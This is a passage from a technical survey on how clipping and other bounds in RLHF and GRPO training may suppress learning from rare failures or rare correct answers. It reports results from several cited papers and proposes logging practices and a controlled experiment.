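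Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to RLHF in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Their trainer starts with whole batches, so that the model also learns from good responses, then gradually narrows each batch to its lowest-scoring responses. They trained GPT-2 to continue text without toxicity and tested it on the most toxic prompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, the risk-averse model scored 2.83, compared with 2.56 for ordinary RLHF (higher is less toxic), with standard deviations below 0.1 over three training runs. The gain was larger on film reviews, where the goal was a positive continuation, but the results also varied more between runs.

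Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-70M with this method at several values of α in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. The table gives the average scores of two of those policies over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses. Higher scores are better, and the two tasks use different scales.

| Task | Trained on | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
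| Harmlessness | Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Training on the worst responses clearly improved results at the bad end of the range. It made results worse elsewhere on film reviews, but not on harmlessness.

Even so, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses is a thousand times rarer than the worst 10%. Keeping only the worst tenth of each batch would give such a failure ten times its usual weight in the batches that contain it, but about 90% of batches still wouldn't contain it. With the ratio clip on, the extra weight would make the opening token reach its lower limit sooner, but the limit would stay the same. These experiments didn't vary the clip, so it's unknown how much of the extra weight would remain after clipping.

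### Separate cost models

A single reward can let helpfulness make up for harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore trains two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes it, PPO then maximises

E[ r − λ(c − d) ]

where r is the reward, c is the cost, d is the highest average cost the developer will accept, and λ is a multiplier that training adjusts. A comparison in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) suggests that the separation helps. PPO with only a reward model beat the starting model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons, and Safe RLHF did so in 76.5%. Safe RLHF also did better on helpfulness.

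The limit can miss rare failures because it applies to the average cost. *Safe RLHF* started with the goal of making every response harmless, but relaxed it because nobody could guarantee that. If 9,999 responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 1,000, the average is about −0.9, which is below a limit of 0.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with max(c, 0), so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The average in the example becomes +0.1, which counts as a violation. RePO's multiplier also never falls, so it still reflects earlier failures during the many batches without one. On Alpaca-7B, the share of responses that the cost model classified as safe was 44.0% before training, 90.6% with Safe RLHF and 96.1%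 with RePO. GPT-4 rated fewer responses safe, at 51.2% for Safe RLHF and 72.0% for RePO.

Other researchers have tightened the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets the cost limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

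These methods change the training objective. In Peng's comparison, the cost model still classified 4% to 9% of responses as unsafe, and both RePO and Safe RLHF kept PPO's ratio clip, so the result can't show how the clip affects a failure hundreds of times rarer.

### Rare correct answers

Mathematics offers better evidence on rare responses, because a checker can identify a correct one with certainty. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group updates the model without including a particular rare kind of correct answer. If μ is the chance of any correct answer, τ is the chance of the rare kind and N is the group size, the probability is

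(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

If a model is right half the time and uses an unusual correct method in 1% of its answers, 92% of groups of eight answers will produce an update without including that method. Those updates make the common correct methods more likely and can make the unusual one less likely, even as overall accuracy rises. Very small groups do less damage because many produce no update, and very large groups do less because they usually include the unusual method.

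Their remedy multiplies a group's advantages by (1 − X/N)^γ, where X of the group's N answers are correct and γ sets the strength of the reduction. Groups with mostly correct answers therefore count for less. They tested it with three algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B and measured the share of mathematics problems the model solved at least once in 256 tries.

| Algorithm | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
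|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| DAPO | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| CISPO | 73.2% | 76.8% |

The first column rises as the ratio clip gets looser, as expected if the clip suppressed rare solutions. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so the clip may not explain the whole increase. CISPO never drops a token, yet it gained 3.6 points from the reweighting, so something other than dropped tokens must cause some of the loss of rare solutions.

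He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that training can fail to reinforce rare correct answers even when the model samples them. They used GRPO to train a model to write formal proofs, with 32 attempts per theorem, and ranked the correct proofs by their initial probability. GRPO usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never raised that of the least likely. They attribute this to the optimiser, because the loss itself doesn't favour likely proofs.

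In a theorem-proving experiment by He and colleagues, the model solved 7,860 theorems in one pass through 9,600 with one round of updates per batch, and 8,008 with two. They suggest that likely proofs reach the clip's upper limit first and stop contributing, which leaves the later updates to the rare ones. If so, the clip was helping the model learn from rare proofs. Among single tokens, rare ones reach the limit first when all are pushed about equally, so the likely proofs were evidently pushed harder here. The second run also had a stronger KL penalty, and He and colleagues didn't report which proofs the clip affected, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

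Training may neglect a rare refusal on a prompt that usually gets a harmful answer, in the same way that it neglects a rare proof. But a rare failure has a negative advantage, so the lower clip applies to it, and these experiments didn't examine that clip.

### What a team should log

A low clip fraction can hide a loss concentrated in a few tokens. This invented batch of 512,000 tokens shows an example, with the tokens sorted by the probability each had when the model sampled it.

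| Probability at sampling | Tokens | Tokens that lost their gradient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 486,400 | 243 | 0.05% |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 25,088 | 1,254 | 5% |
| Below 0.01 | 512 | 205 | 40% |
| All | 512,000 | 1,702 | 0.33% |

Clipping has removed the gradient of 40% of the rarest tokens while the overall clip fraction was only 0.33%. A team should therefore record the clip fraction by token probability, and separately for the upper and lower limits, counting only tokens that lost their gradient. Saving a random sample of these tokens with the surrounding text lets people read what training is discarding. The team also needs a matching sample of tokens that kept their gradient, because the published audits don't include that comparison.

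A team can spot a rare failure in the rewards by comparing scores before and after the bound. In a batch of 1,000 responses where one failure scores −1,000 and the rest score 0, the average raw reward is −1. With a clip at ±5, it is −0.005. The team would see almost no sign of the failure in the clipped average, but would see it at once in the lowest raw score. For gradients, the team needs to log the length before clipping and the factor by which the clip reduced it, since the clipped length can never exceed the threshold.

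For importance weights, the share truncated should come with the amount of weight removed. SWIFT calculates the effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, like this:

ESS = 1 / E[(w / E[w])²]

If one response out of 1,024 has a weight of 5 and the rest have 1, the ESS is 0.985, close to the ideal of 1. Capping the weights at 2 raises it to 0.999. Neither number would alarm anyone, even if that response were the only failure in the batch. The ESS is good for detecting when many weights have spread out, but it doesn't show what kind of response a single large weight belongs to.

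The most informative log would record data for individual responses. A separate classifier could flag possible failures, and the trainer could save each flagged response's raw reward, bounded reward, advantage and weights, along with the tokens clipped at each update and the gradient factor for its batch. With about 51 true failures in 500 batches, people could read every case, provided the classifier didn't raise too many false alarms.

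### A controlled test

A team can see from its logs that a bound removed something, but it needs an experiment to find out whether the removal mattered. It could plant a harmless, easily recognised behaviour, such as opening a reply with a fixed, odd sentence. It would fine-tune copies of one model to do this in 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 responses, then train each copy with a large penalty for the sentence.

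Each version of the run would change only one of the lower ratio clip, the reward clip, the division by the standard deviation, the cap on importance weights, or the gradient threshold. The trainer would need to make several updates per batch, because otherwise the ratio clip would never take effect. The runs should test two penalties, such as −10 and −1,000, to check whether a larger penalty has a larger effect on the model.

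A fixed sentence is easy to measure because a program can calculate its probability on any prompt by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a team counted occurrences instead, it would need about 470,000 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The team would still have to look for paraphrases, in case the model had only learned to reword the sentence. Angell and colleagues estimate such rates by altering the model's internal activity to make the behaviour more common, sampling from the altered model, and using importance weights to recover the original rate. Their method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

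A team could separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the bounds by making two comparisons. First, it can compare how much the sentence's log-probability falls per sampled occurrence, because some runs sample the sentence more often than others. Second, it can save the model, the optimiser's state and the batch whenever the sentence appears, then repeat the updates with one bound changed. Similar matched updates isolated the clip's effect on entropy.

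The team would still need full runs, because a looser bound might remove the penalised sentence faster and then make training collapse. It should compare these runs at equal average reward as well as at equal numbers of steps. It could also plant a rare good behaviour and reward it to test the upper clip, which penalising a sentence hardly tests.

Comparing results at the three starting rates shows whether the main problem is the bounds or a shortage of sampled failures. At 1 in 100, a batch of 1,024 responses contains about ten failures for the bounds to act on. At 1 in 10,000, most batches contain none. If changing a bound makes a clear difference at 1 in 100 but almost none at 1 in 10,000, the team should look for more failures before it adjusts the clip.
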